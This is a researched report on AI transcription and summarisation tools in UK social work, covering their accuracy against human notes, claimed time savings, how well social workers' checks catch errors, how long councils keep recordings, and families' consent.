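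In a University of Edinburgh study, Sanabria and colleagues (2023) collected nearly 40 hours of conversation over video calls for the *Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus*. The speakers had a wide range of accents, and some spoke English as a second language. Whisper, the most accurate system tested, got 19.7% of words wrong, compared with 2.7% when it transcribed Americans reading clearly aloud. At the higher rate, an hour's conversation would contain nearly 1,800 mistakes.

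Accent explains only part of that difference. People on video calls interrupt each other and leave sentences unfinished, which they don't do when reading aloud. They also do this during home visits, so the Edinburgh figure is a better guide for social work than the figure for reading aloud. Speech recognition has improved since 2023, and Beam has changed its supplier. A council could find out how much these changes have helped by testing the current product on local voices, including children's.

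For people with speech impairments, there is evidence of invented text as well as misheard words. In the *Careless Whisper* study, the recogniser invented phrases in 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from people without it. This difference is modest but adds up over a long conversation. Kingston's evaluation of Magic Notes found limitations with people who had low verbal skills or lacked mental capacity, because a conversation with little detail could produce an inaccurate transcript. Testing with these groups was continuing, according to the case study.

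A social worker taking notes may also struggle with an unfamiliar accent, but she can ask the speaker to repeat himself, and after a year with a family she will have learnt how the grandfather speaks. A transcription tool that gets his words wrong on the first visit will probably keep getting them wrong.

### What people leave out of their notes

Parker accepts that AI transcription, used responsibly, may give results "as good or better than a stretched social worker's own notes", but she cites no figures. Researchers have studied how well people record interviews, including some of the conversations that matter in child protection.

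The most relevant study, *Accuracy of investigators' verbatim notes of their forensic interviews with alleged child abuse victims* (Lamb, Orbach and colleagues, 2000), compared investigators' notes from 20 interviews with audio recordings. The investigators had made the notes at the time and intended them to be word for word. The notes left out 57% of what the interviewers had said and 25% of the details that the children gave about the alleged abuse.

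The missing questions were a less obvious problem. Investigators of child abuse try to use open prompts, such as "Tell me what happened", because young children may agree with a suggestion to please an adult. A detail that a child volunteers is therefore more reliable than one that follows "Did he touch you?" In the notes, only 44% of the children's details appeared with the right type of prompt. Investigators tended to attribute details to questions that were more open than the ones they had asked, so anyone relying on the notes would have thought the interviews were better and the children's accounts more spontaneous than they were.

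These were trained investigators who wrote as they listened and tried to capture every word. Social workers on a home visit usually have a broader aim and often write up their notes afterwards, so they probably lose more. Studies of memory also suggest that notes written afterwards lose detail. Warren and Woodall (1999) asked experienced interviewers to recall conversations with children straight after holding them, and found that they remembered the main events much better than their own questions. Bruck, Ceci and Francoeur (1999) tested mothers three days after they had talked to their four-year-olds about a play session. The mothers could give the gist, but they had trouble remembering whether the child had volunteered a detail or merely agreed with it.

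People also record things that did not happen. Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *How accurate is the medical record?*, sent actors to see 36 American doctors, who did not know which of their patients were actors. The actors secretly recorded 105 appointments, and the researchers compared the recordings with the doctors' notes. They found 636 errors, with at least one in 90% of the notes. In 455 cases the doctor had left something out, and in the other 181 the note recorded something that had not happened, such as a question the doctor never asked or an examination they never did.

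Some of those false entries may have come from electronic forms that supply standard text for the doctor to amend. Busy social workers might do something similar when they work from last month's visit note. Whatever the cause, the results show that people and machines both leave things out and both add false information. Doctors' false entries tend to be routine ones, such as "lungs clear", which are easy to write without thinking because they match what the doctor expected to find. The false report of suicidal thoughts was different, since the conversation had apparently given no reason to expect it.

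Morgan's description of his council's tool as "a Dictaphone and a typist" fits the recording and the transcript, and a transcript that preserves most of the questions would be a great improvement on the notes that Lamb and colleagues examined. The description does not fit the summary. Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies* reports three researchers' view that medical AI scribes behave more like another clinician in the room than like a stenographer, because they select, judge and bring in assumptions. A typist who was unsure of a word would leave a gap or ask about it. The summary is closer to a colleague's note, and should be compared with the note that the social worker would otherwise have written herself.

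### Omissions and inventions as evidence

Suppose a social worker asks a six-year-old girl, "Does Daddy hit you?", and she says, "Yes." The social worker writes, "She told me that Daddy hits her." Nothing in the note is invented, but it leaves out the question, so a judge cannot tell that the idea came from the adult. An AI summary might leave out the question too. But the tool is better than handwritten notes for this kind of fault because it also produces a transcript, where the girl's lawyer could find the question if the council still has it.

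Now suppose the summary adds, "She said she was frightened of going home," when the girl said nothing of the kind. A single invention like this is usually more dangerous than a single omission when the court is deciding whether the council has proved its case. The council gains an extra fact to rely on, and the parent, who may not have been in the room, has to persuade a judge that something in an official record never happened. If a remark is missing instead, the parent can try to fill the gap by giving evidence about it, and the gap itself proves little because everyone in court knows that notes are incomplete.

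Leaving something out of a record can change the meaning of what remains. "I hit him once, when he ran into the road, and I've felt sick about it ever since" becomes different evidence if the summary includes only "I hit him". Omissions are also far more common than inventions. If the proportions that Asgari and colleagues found in medical notes held for social work, a lawyer who checked an AI summary only for inventions would miss about three-quarters of its serious errors.

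A social worker can also explain her own errors more easily than a tool's. If she wrote a false sentence herself, she can tell the court what she heard and why she worded it that way, and her answer may reveal that she misunderstood a joke or confused two visits. If a tool wrote the sentence and she approved it without noticing the error, she can say only that she does not remember the remark. Unless the recording survives, the judge then has less information than a poor handwritten note would have provided. If it does survive, even a bad AI summary is easier to correct than a good note made from memory.

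## What do councils gain, and does checking catch the errors?

Councils buy AI transcription tools mainly to save time, and the tools probably do save some. How much is unclear, because most published figures are estimates or staff's own accounts. The saving depends on how carefully social workers check the drafts, and councils, suppliers and ministers all rely on that check to keep false statements out of the record.

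### How many councils and social workers use them

By February 2026, 85 local authorities were using AI transcription tools in social care, according to Ada Lovelace Institute research summarised by CARE. England has 153 councils with social care duties, Scotland has 32 and Wales has 22. The 85 therefore make up about two in five councils if the count covers all three nations, or more than half of English councils if all are in England. The count doesn't measure how much each council uses the tools, so a council with ten licences in one adults' team counts the same as Dumfries and Galloway, which has about 300 regular users.

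The usual estimate is that about a third of social workers use AI transcription tools. Parker gave that figure in November 2025 for generative AI tools "with transcription capabilities", drawing on a poll reported that June in Community Care's *Use of AI rising among social workers, poll finds*. The poll was about using AI for daily social work tasks, so the third may include people who only use Copilot to edit emails. An earlier poll by the same magazine, in October 2024, found that 21% of 713 social workers used generative AI, as Stephenson and Samuel reported in *AI in social work*. People who answer a magazine's poll about AI may be keener on it, or more worried about it, than their colleagues. The rise between the two polls is still believable, and the current share is probably higher than a third, since the later poll is now 18 months old.

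### Paperwork, vacancies and budgets

In a British Association of Social Workers (BASW) survey, 350 social workers reported working an average of 45 hours a week, including 29 at a computer or on paperwork and 11 face to face with children and families. Sarah Rothera of Research in Practice, which supports evidence-informed social care, cites the survey in her 2025 report for the Department for Education on AI in case recording. She also cites BASW's larger 2023 survey, in which almost two-thirds of respondents said they could not finish their work in their contracted hours and nearly half named staffing levels among their biggest workplace challenges.

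A tool that drafts notes has an obvious appeal. More than four in five respondents to research for the regulator, Social Work England, thought AI could ease workloads and improve wellbeing, according to Social Work Today's *New research finds strong support for AI to ease social workers’ workloads* (2026). That research dates from spring 2025 and measured what respondents hoped AI would do, not whether it had done so.

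Councils also need to save money. *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care* (Government Transformation) reports that the institute's researchers found financial pressure and staff shortages among the main reasons for adoption. Managers told the researchers they were under pressure to show a return on the investment. *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe* (Eichler, November 2026) reported that an AI tool could help replace more than 20 jobs that Worcestershire's county council was cutting.

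Ministers are enthusiastic too. On 20 November 2026 the government published non-statutory guidance for England, the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), and announced that AI would "slash administrative burden on staff". Josh MacAlister, the children's minister, said that cutting some of the admin would give social workers more time to listen to children and work with families. He had led the 2022 independent review of children's social care, which recommended better technology as one way to reduce paperwork.

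### What the pilots found

The government's main example came from adult social care in Swindon, where an AI tool cut administrative time by 63%, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026). The time to write up a Care Act assessment, which establishes what support an adult needs, fell from four hours to one and a half. This is a 62.5% cut, so the two figures may well be the same result. The announcement doesn't give the number of assessments or explain how the council timed them.

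The assessment conversation also shortened from 90 minutes to 30, which the department presents as a gain. It may be one, if social workers had been stopping every few minutes to type. But people may also have less chance to explain a complicated life, and the figures do not show which explanation is right. The department also reports that the tool particularly helped staff with visual impairments and those whose first language is not English, a benefit that an average would hide.

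*How Microsoft AI Can Save 225,000 Social Care Hours Annually* (Potter, 2026) gives a much larger figure, estimating that Lancashire County Council could save 225,000 hours a year by using Microsoft AI across social care. That is equivalent to 140 full-time posts if each employee works about 1,600 hours a year. It would be unwise to budget on this estimate without knowing how many minutes it assumes for each task and whether it subtracts the time spent checking.

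Rothera's report is more cautious. She reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 people from government, councils, universities and suppliers, and ran two focus groups with practitioners and managers who used AI for recording. She acknowledges that her research didn't include children and families. Councils told her that they were producing notes, reports and minutes faster. Her clearest measurement comes from a time audit in North Yorkshire, where the average time to find a safety plan fell from three minutes to ten seconds. But that tool searches existing records rather than writing new ones, so there is much less to check afterwards.

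Some users told Rothera that drafting tools shift social workers' time from typing to checking the AI's output. She also cites research on other office workers in which the less skilled and less experienced gained the most productivity. If this holds in social work, newly qualified staff may save the most time on drafts but be the least able to spot subtle misstatements in them.

The most enthusiastic accounts come from social workers interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute. BASW quotes one who could not imagine doing the job without the tool and another who no longer turned on a laptop at weekends. One said it had halved their workload, and one was seeing four times as many people a month. Some felt it picked up things they would have forgotten and left them freer to engage with the person in front of them. A social worker who isn't writing can watch a father's face when his partner answers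 for him, a benefit that measures of time saved would not capture. These self-reports show that some social workers gain a great deal, but they don't show how much the average one gains.

### Justice Transcribe

The most detailed public figures come from probation. The Ministry of Justice and HM Prison and Probation Service developed Justice Transcribe, which records and summarises meetings between probation officers and the people they supervise. The ministry reported that an early pilot in Kent, Surrey, Sussex and Wales cut note-taking time by 75%, and that staff rated the tool 4.5 out of 5. All probation officers got the tool between February and March 2026.

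The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, published a case study of the tool that October, titled *Productivity improvement*. It includes an estimate that the tool could save 450,000 staff hours a year, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. Staff said they spent less time writing, kept better records and engaged more effectively with the people they supervised.

The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) shows how one such total is built. Between 7 October 2025 and 29 July 2026, staff used the tool to summarise over 1.2 million meetings. The ministry assumes that each use saves around ten minutes:

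1,200,000 meetings × 10 minutes = 12,000,000 minutes = 200,000 hours

The number of meetings is measured from the software's usage records, but the ministry calls the ten-minute saving a "broad operational assumption" and the result "an illustrative estimate only". If the real saving were five minutes, the total would be 100,000 hours.

At the same rate of use, probation officers would use the tool in about 1.5 million meetings over a full year and save about 250,000 hours. To save 450,000 hours at ten minutes per meeting, they would need to use it in 2.7 million meetings a year. They may reach that number, because the national rollout finished more than halfway through the period the Ministry of Justice counted. The larger estimate might also assume a bigger saving per meeting. In June the ministry had published its own annual forecast and said it was modelled, "not a measure of observed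 time saved".

Social workers could save more or less time than probation officers. A family assessment is usually longer than a note of a supervision appointment, so a tool can replace more typing. But a longer document also gives the tool more opportunities to make errors and takes longer to check.

### What the evaluations leave out

In *Artificial intelligence & justice* (July 2026), Holli Sargeant, a University of Cambridge researcher, reviewed the evidence on AI in administrative, civil and family justice for the Nuffield Foundation, which also funds the Ada Lovelace Institute. She mapped 45 tools in use or in development and found a public evaluation for only a small minority. The evaluations covered efficiency and task performance reasonably well but had little about fairness or people's experience. She found no study of how an AI-assisted process in a UK justice setting affected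 an individual whose case went through it.

Her review concerns justice settings, but she says the same conditions exist in social care, including reliance on self-reported results and internal evaluation. The Swindon figures fit her description. They measure how long staff took, and the only benefit described for the adults being assessed is that they will get more of a social worker's time. Whether families get that time depends on how councils use the hours saved.

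Social workers already work well beyond their contracted hours, so Rothera thinks any net time saving would probably go into shorter working weeks rather than the benefit that ministers advertise. Shorter weeks would still be a real improvement for social workers who have been typing until the early hours, and could reduce mistakes caused by tiredness.

Other managers have different plans. One told the Ada Lovelace researchers that they wanted to test whether social workers could make two home visits a day instead of one. A council that does this, or cuts posts because it expects to save time, uses up the saved time that social workers could have spent checking drafts. Doubling the visits also doubles the number of summaries to check. One social worker said her team talked more often about how much time the tool had saved than about quality.

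### Who checks, and against what?

The social worker who made the visit checks the draft. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* reports that social workers assume full responsibility for what the tools produce, but differ significantly on how much oversight the tools need. A summary of the same research in Information for Practice, *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026), describes them as fully accountable "despite lack of training and guidance". The institute warned that they could face professional or legal consequences for errors made by the software.

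This arrangement is somewhat unfair to the social worker, who didn't choose the product, the instructions given to its language model or the number of visits in her week. Isabelle Trowler, the government's chief social worker for children in England, partly recognised this when she welcomed the November guidance and said that organisations must take responsibility for governing the tools and supporting their use. But the social worker is still the only professional who can compare the draft with her memory of the visit. Her manager can see that a paragraph is badly written or doesn't fit the rest of the file, but can't know whether a mother said what it attributes to her.

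A social worker might check the draft against her memory, any notes she took, the transcript or the recording. Each check takes a different amount of time and catches different errors. Suppose a visit lasts 60 minutes and she would need 45 minutes to type the note herself. The transcript would be about 9,000 words long and take her about 36 minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

| How she checks | Time taken | Time saved compared with typing | What she could miss |
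|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the summary and relies on memory | 5 minutes | 40 minutes | Anything plausible that she doesn't clearly remember |
| Reads the whole transcript as well | 41 minutes | 4 minutes | Misheard or invented words in the transcript itself |
| Reads the summary and replays the whole visit | 65 minutes | None: it costs 20 minutes more | Little that is audible |

Replaying the recording of the visit would alone take 15 minutes longer than typing the note. The full check therefore takes more time than the tool saves, even before she corrects anything. The large savings that councils report are only possible if most social workers do something closer to what the first row describes.

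She could instead replay only the passages behind the most important statements, such as an admission or a threat. If there were five of these passages and each took three minutes to find and hear, she would spend 20 minutes in all and still save 25. This would catch a serious invention, because an invented statement has to appear in the summary before it can mislead anyone. It would be much less likely to catch omissions, because nothing in the summary would prompt her to look for a missing remark.

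The CQC, which regulates health and adult social care in England, accepts in *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* that human oversight can add to workload. It also warns that staff may lack the training or confidence to check what AI produces. More time and training would help, but people would still tend to read a document less critically when it looks finished.

### Why careful people miss errors

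Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output and to look less hard for evidence against it. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They found the bias in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent it. Much of the research concerned cockpits and control rooms rather than social work, but it gives reason to doubt that telling social workers to check everything will catch the errors.

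A closer comparison comes from American medicine, where Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors to answer simulated patient messages using replies drafted by AI. The researchers had planted errors in four of the drafts. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors and sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unchanged. The simulation was small, and the doctors had not met the patients. A social worker has the advantage of having been at the visit, so she can check the draft against her memory, but that advantage weakens if she opens the draft three days and eight visits later.

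Rothera cites a survey by Lee and colleagues (2025) of 319 people who used generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported putting less critical thought into the task, while those with more confidence in their own skills reported putting in more. The answers are self-reported and show only an association, but they suggest that as a tool's record improves, its remaining errors may become harder to catch.

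Suppose a group of councils produces 50,000 summaries a year, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious false statement. These numbers are assumptions, not findings. The tools would produce 50 such statements a year. If review caught 90% of them, it would remove 45 and leave five on file:

50,000 × 0.001 × (1 − 0.9) = 5

If social workers caught only a third of the errors, as the American doctors did, about 33 would remain. Few of those would reach a court, but five or 33 families would have a serious falsehood in an official record, and the council would not know which ones.

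Reaching 90% is harder because the errors are rare. On these assumptions, a social worker who approves 200 summaries a year would meet one serious false statement every five years, or one in about 1,000 drafts. People are bad at searching for rare things. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Reading a case note is a different task, but boredom would probably affect it just as much.

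Reviewers are more likely to catch startling errors than believable ones. The social worker whose tool invented suicidal thoughts caught the mistake, and any reader would have a good chance of noticing something so startling. A sentence saying that a mother "sometimes feels overwhelmed by the children's behaviour" would be harder to catch if the tool had invented it, because it might well be true. Believable errors are therefore the most likely to reach a judge, and they are also the hardest for a parent to have corrected.

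Sargeant found that policy and judicial guidance treat human oversight as the main safeguard, but no UK evaluation in her review examined whether it was effective or whether people could sustain it. A council could test this without much difficulty. With staff's agreement, it could plant known errors in practice drafts based on acted conversations and count how many its social workers caught, both on a training day and at the end of an ordinary week.

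### Writing as part of thinking

CARE reports that Andrew Reece of BASW worries that people won't check the summaries. He also argues that writing is how social workers make sense of what they have heard. If the tool writes the note, they may lose some of that thinking, even if the summary is accurate.

A mother might say three times during a visit that everything is fine. As the social worker types the third "fine", she may remember that the mother looked at her partner each time before answering, and begin to wonder why. The AI summary would probably say once that the mother reported no concerns. That would be hard to fault as inaccurate, and the social worker could approve it in a minute without ever wondering about the mother's glances.

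Some experimental evidence supports the idea that producing text has a value of its own. Slamecka and Graf (1978) showed that people remember words better when they generate them than when they only read them. Word lists are much simpler than families, but the result is relevant to a social worker's evidence because she may have to explain the visit to a court a year later. Parker has asked how AI summaries affect what professionals retain and understand of their own conversations. Participants at a roundtable described in Social Work England's *Exploring artificial intelligence (AI) in social work practice* also discussed over-reliance and the loss of skills.

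The case against Reece is that much case recording involves little thought. A social worker entering the same details in a third form at 11 at night is unlikely to have an insight about the family, and might think more clearly after sleep. Social workers could use the time saved to reflect properly, perhaps with a supervisor.

They would have to get that time first. In the BASW survey of 350 social workers, 32% spent no time on reflective practice in a typical week and another 42% spent less than an hour. For many, writing up a visit may be the only time in the week they stop to think about one family. A council could protect some of that thinking time by using the tool to record what people said and leaving the social worker to write her own analysis of what it means for the child. She would save less time, but she would have worked out her reasons before a barrister questioned her about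 them.

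## How long is the recording kept, and can a family refuse it?

Eight councils that use Beam's transcription tool publish how long they keep its data, with periods ranging from 30 to 90 days. At these councils, a recording made before care proceedings began would normally be deleted before the final hearing. All eight let people refuse to be recorded, though a parent under investigation may not feel free to do so.

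### Testing the 30-day figure

Lefley's claim that the tools delete audio "in 30 days as standard" is right for some councils. Tameside Council's *Privacy Notice* sets a 30-day limit in children's services. Cornwall Council's *Privacy Notice* has the same limit, and Camden Council's *Adult Social Care use of BEAM/Magic Notes* gives one month, but these two documents cover only adults.

Nottinghamshire County Council's *Magic Notes Privacy Notice* and Redcar and Cleveland Borough Council's *Magic Notes Privacy Notice*, which cover adults and children, set longer retention periods, as does Argyll and Bute Council's *Beam Notes* in Scotland. Bedford Borough Council's *Data Protection Privacy Statement* and, in Wales, Conwy County Borough Council's *Privacy notice for Magic Notes* allow three times as long as Tameside.

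| Council | Service | What Beam deletes | Maximum period | Basis for recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tameside | Children's | Personal data, with no separate period for audio | 30 days | Consent |
| Cornwall | Adults' | Recordings | 30 days | Public task, plus consent to record |
| Camden | Adults' | Recordings | One month | Public task, with a chance to object |
| Nottinghamshire | Adults' and children's | All personal data in the tool | 40 days | Public task, with a chance to object |
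| Argyll and Bute | Social work, including child protection | Recordings and transcripts | 60 days | Consent |
| Redcar and Cleveland | Adults' and children's | All personal data in the tool | 70 days | Public task, with a chance to object |
| Bedford | Adults' and children's | Recordings and transcripts | 90 days | Public task, plus explicit consent to record |
| Conwy | Council services generally | Recordings and transcripts | 90 days | Consent |

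Of the six councils whose notices extend beyond adult care, only Tameside deletes at 30 days. The table covers eight customers of one supplier, which is not a representative sample, so it cannot show what is typical. It does show that 30 days is one of several settings, and that Lefley's claim is too broad as a description of what councils do. Thirty days could still be the default.

Her concern about lost evidence applies to the transcript as well as the audio. At most of these councils, both are deleted from Beam's system on the same timetable, leaving only the summary and whatever else the social worker copied into the case record. Argyll and Bute keeps child protection register records for 100 years from the child's birth, so a mistaken summary could stay on file for up to a century after the recording that would correct it is deleted.

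### Who sets the period?

Beam tells social workers that their own organisation sets the retention period. On its data security page, it also refers to a "client-specific data retention policy" and invites users to ask what theirs is. A council that wants to keep recordings for longer does not need to wait for Beam to redesign anything, even if Lefley is right that vendors won't change their designs unprompted. Redcar and Cleveland's retention period is already more than twice Tameside's, and both councils use Beam.

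Suppose a mother disputes a note on day 25, and the software only lets the council set one retention period for all recordings. Extending that period to save her recording would also keep everyone else's. To keep only hers, the council would need a tool that can exempt a single recording from deletion, or the social worker would have to download the file and store it securely elsewhere.

### Set against the length of a court case

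Care proceedings have a limit of 26 weeks, or 182 days. If a social worker records a visit on the day the council applies to court, and the council keeps audio for 90 days, Beam will delete the recording 92 days before the limit. For most councils in the table, the recording would be deleted sooner.

Many cases also overrun. Care and supervision cases took an average of 36 weeks (252 days) in the last three months of 2025, according to *Family Court Statistics Quarterly* (2026), so the same recording would be deleted 162 days before the average case ended. HMCTS (2026), the courts service, gives a more recent figure of 32.9 weeks for June 2026, but this covers all public family law cases, so it doesn't show that care cases have become faster.

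In *Re M* (1994), the House of Lords held that a court should judge the threshold as things stood when the council first took protective action, provided the protection had continued. The recordings that matter most, including any that contain a disputed remark, are therefore likely to come from visits weeks or months before the court application.

An extra month or two can still make a difference, because many parents first see the council's full evidence when it applies to court. Suppose a social worker visited a father four weeks before the application. Court rules normally put the case management hearing, where the judge plans the case, between the 12th and 18th working day of proceedings, which would be six or seven weeks after the visit. Under Nottinghamshire's 40-day limit, the recording would already have been deleted. Under Redcar's or Bedford's limit, it would still exist, and the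 father's solicitor could ask the judge to order the council to preserve it. If the visit had been four months before the application, none of the eight councils would still have the audio in Beam's system.

### Why councils delete recordings

UK data protection law sets no fixed time limit for keeping a recording. An organisation may hold only the personal data it needs for its purpose (data minimisation), and may keep it in identifiable form only for as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation). How long a council may keep a recording therefore depends on what it says the recording is for.

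If a meeting is recorded only to produce a note, a council no longer needs the audio once the social worker has checked and approved the draft. Argyll and Bute takes roughly this view. It says Beam keeps recordings for transcription and quality assurance, then deletes them in line with data minimisation. The council does not intend them to be part of the permanent case record.

A council could define the purpose more broadly. Beam suggests that staff tell clients who ask that the only reason for recording is "to make sure your notes are accurate". If accuracy is the purpose, the council has a good case for keeping the audio until the family has had a chance to challenge the note. Accuracy is also a principle of data protection law, so a council with a clear reason for keeping recordings longer should be able to defend doing so, though it could not easily defend keeping every recording forever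 in case one became useful.

Families have their own reasons to want a recording deleted. A recording of a home visit may include a woman's account of a rape, a child crying, and an argument about money that had nothing to do with the social worker's concerns. The recording preserves these in the family's own voices, even if a summary leaves them out. Beam says only the person who made a recording can see its data by default, but a small group of vetted Beam employees may also have access for account management.

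Longer retention also increases how much an intruder could steal. For a council that records 1,000 hours of conversation a week, the amount held at any time would be:

1,000 × 30 ÷ 7 ≈ 4,300 hours with a 30-day period

1,000 × 90 ÷ 7 ≈ 12,900 hours with a 90-day period

1,000 × 365 ÷ 7 ≈ 52,000 hours with a one-year period

Access requests are another reason. People can ask a council for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, including recordings. Before releasing a recording, staff may have to listen to it to find and remove information about other people. If a family's file contained 40 hours of audio, one request could take a member of staff a full working week. Searching and redacting a written summary is much quicker.

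Once the council deletes a recording, it no longer has to prepare it for the parent who requested it. Tameside has up to a month to answer a request, and it deletes the data after 30 days. Destroying information to prevent its disclosure is a criminal offence, but it is a defence to show that the deletion would have happened anyway. A mother who asks for her recording a week after the visit might therefore learn that it has been deleted without anyone having committed that offence.

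She could do better by also using her right to restrict processing, which lets a person have an organisation keep data it no longer needs if she needs it to establish or defend a legal claim. Several of the eight councils list this right in their notices, but none explains that it could help a parent save a recording. A parent without a lawyer is unlikely to work this out within 30 days.

### Is storage a real obstacle?

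JUSTICE wants any new standard to take account of "practical storage capacity constraints", according to Legal Futures. Speech needs little space. At 64 kilobits a second, which is ample for a conversation, an hour of audio takes up:

64 kilobits × 3,600 seconds ÷ 8 = 28,800 kilobytes, or about 29 megabytes

If 300 social workers each recorded five hours a week for 46 weeks a year, they would produce 69,000 hours of audio. That is about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive that costs less than a laptop.

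Keeping audio only for court cases would need even less storage per council. Today's Family Lawyer reports that councils and others started 4,160 public law cases in England and Wales between January and March 2026, which would be about 16,600 a year at that rate. If each case involved 20 hours of recorded conversation, a year's recordings for both countries would take up just under ten terabytes.

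Storage capacity is a weak reason for deleting a recording after 30 days, even though secure storage with backups costs more than a portable drive and suppliers may charge for it. Staff time is a better reason, because someone has to control access to the recordings, answer requests for them and delete them when they are no longer needed.

### The duty to preserve evidence

Routine deletion becomes harder to justify once a council expects to go to court. In larger civil claims, a practice direction requires lawyers to tell their clients to preserve relevant documents as soon as litigation is contemplated, expressly including electronic documents that would otherwise be deleted under a retention policy. The practice direction does not govern care proceedings, so a parent could not enforce it there, but it offers a model for family cases.

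The family court can order disclosure under its own rules, which define a document as anything in which information is recorded, including audio. Judges expect councils to disclose relevant material even when it damages the council's case. But the court cannot obtain a recording that Beam deleted before the case began. A judge may look unfavourably on a council that allowed a recording to be deleted after learning that a parent disputed it. It would be harder to criticise a council whose recording was deleted on its published timetable before anyone complained.

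A council can usually tell when it should stop deleting recordings. Social workers normally meet the council's lawyers before it sends parents the letter warning of court action, and litigation is clearly foreseeable from that meeting onwards.

The police have a clearer duty to keep recordings. Under the *Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 Code of Practice under Part II*, criminal investigators must retain material that may be relevant, including recordings of interviews and drafts of witness statements that differ from the final version. If they charge someone, they must keep it at least until the case ends. If the court imprisons the defendant, they must normally keep it until release. The joint procedure that Lefley cites, which emphasises original audio, is consistent with this older statutory code.

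According to Surrey Police's *Audio/Visually Recorded Interviews*, the force's criminal justice unit prepares a full verbatim transcript of a recorded interview only if a team leader authorises it. The force keeps the recording as the lasting record and can produce a transcript when a case requires one. Councils using Beam Notes, by contrast, transcribe every recording and then delete it.

Detectives keep recordings of interviews because they are investigating a particular offence, whereas most social work visits never lead to court. If councils had to keep recordings of every visit, they would hold intimate material about many families who never have a dispute with them. The case for following the police rule is stronger when the council is considering taking a family to court.

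A duty to retain evidence also doesn't guarantee that people will use AI well. In August 2026, police forces in England and Wales were told to pause some uses of generative AI, including preparing court statements (Police Professional, *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI*, 2026). The following month, the Court of Appeal gave judgment in a case where an officer had used Microsoft Copilot to write a victim's statement. The officer had asked the software to make the statement as "tear-jerking" as possible (Dolan and Hill, *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, 2026). A reader can learn far more about the statement from that instruction than from the finished text, so a council preserving evidence for court should keep the instructions given to the tool and its first draft as well as the audio.

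Brett Dixon, vice-president of the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, has asked for similar protection in the justice system. New Law Journal reported that he included keeping the audio among the safeguards he wanted for AI transcription when he commented on government plans for research into the technology.

### Keeping some recordings for longer

The simplest change would be to keep every recording for a year. This would cover an average 36-week care case if the visit took place no more than 16 weeks before the application. The council described above would then hold 52,000 hours of audio at any time instead of 4,300, nearly all of it about families who never needed the recordings.

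A more selective policy would suspend deletion when the council first considers proceedings. Few families reach that stage, so the policy would require little extra storage and have little effect on privacy. But it would not save recordings that had already been deleted. If a council with a 30-day limit sends its warning letter in June, it has already deleted the recordings of visits in March and April, and those visits may have prompted the letter. In an emergency there may be no letter, so an application to court would also have to stop deletion. Someone would have to remember to suspend deletion, unless the case management system did it automatically.

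A council could instead keep the recording until the family has seen the note. It might send the note within two weeks and allow another four for a reply, deleting the audio only if nobody objects. These six weeks would fit within Redcar's existing 70-day limit. Parents and social workers would also check the note while they still remembered the conversation, which would help correct innocent mistakes long before any court case.

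This would take more work than it sounds. Some parents would need the note read to them or translated. If a woman had spoken privately about her partner's violence, the council could not send the same note to both of them. Parents might also miss the importance of a sentence when they first read it. The mother in the earlier example, who has a glass of wine once her son is asleep, might not object to "drinking alcohol in the evenings" until it became an allegation of neglect. Her failure to reply should not count as agreement with the note.

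Keeping only the transcript would be cheaper than keeping the audio, because a transcript takes up hardly any space and is easier to redact. Checking the summary against it would also reveal many of the summary's faults. But the transcript would include any sentence the speech recogniser had invented, so it would not be enough on its own when a parent denies having said the words.

The family could also have a copy of the recording. The Family Justice Council, which advises on the family justice system, has suggested that agencies develop policies on offering open recording, in response to parents secretly recording social workers. Community Care reports that the aim is to tackle a breakdown in trust. A parent with her own copy would not depend on the agency's deletion date. But she might post it online, or a violent partner might find it and hear what she had said about him. The Family Justice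 Council's guidance also warned that covert recording poses risks to children. Some of those risks, such as a child's private words being passed around, could arise with open recording too.

If a parent produced her copy a year later, the council might suspect that she had edited it. To be able to check, the council could keep a digital fingerprint of the original, which is a short code calculated from the file. An altered copy would produce a different code. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the conversation, so the council could keep it for years after deleting the audio.

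For most councils, the best compromise is probably to keep recordings for around 90 days and suspend deletion as soon as a family disputes a note or the council considers proceedings. This would still lose recordings of some older visits, but it would protect far more of the relevant evidence than a 30-day rule, without building up an archive of everyone's home life.

### Consent and objection

Councils disagree about whether they need a family's consent to record. Tameside, Conwy and Argyll and Bute rely on consent. Nottinghamshire, Redcar and Camden rely on "public task", a legal basis for using personal data when this is necessary for an official function. These three promise to tell people about the recording and not to use the tool if anyone objects at the start. Bedford and Cornwall rely on public task for their social care work but also ask for consent to record.

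The difference between consent and public task matters most when a parent says nothing. Consent requires a clear yes, so the social worker should leave the tool off. Under public task, she can start recording once she has told the family, and it is up to them to object. A parent who is frightened or has only half understood may find it much harder to object than to withhold consent.

If a father objects halfway through a visit, Nottinghamshire stops recording but uses what it has already captured, because otherwise there would be no notes of the first half. Redcar does the same. Beam, however, suggests that staff tell clients who change their minds, "We can stop and delete the recording instantly". A Nottinghamshire social worker who said this would contradict her council's policy.

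If councils delete recordings on request, a parent in a disputed case who regrets an admission could withdraw consent and remove the evidence that he made it. Data protection law allows an organisation to refuse erasure when it needs the data for legal claims, so a council that expects proceedings need not always delete the recording. It should tell parents about this exception before they agree to be recorded.

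Consent is legally valid only if a person gives it freely, and consent given to a public authority may not count as free because of the imbalance of power. That imbalance is especially large between a parent and a social worker who may recommend removing the child. The parent might reasonably fear that refusing will look like hiding something, or that "mother declined to be recorded" will go in the file as a sign of poor cooperation.

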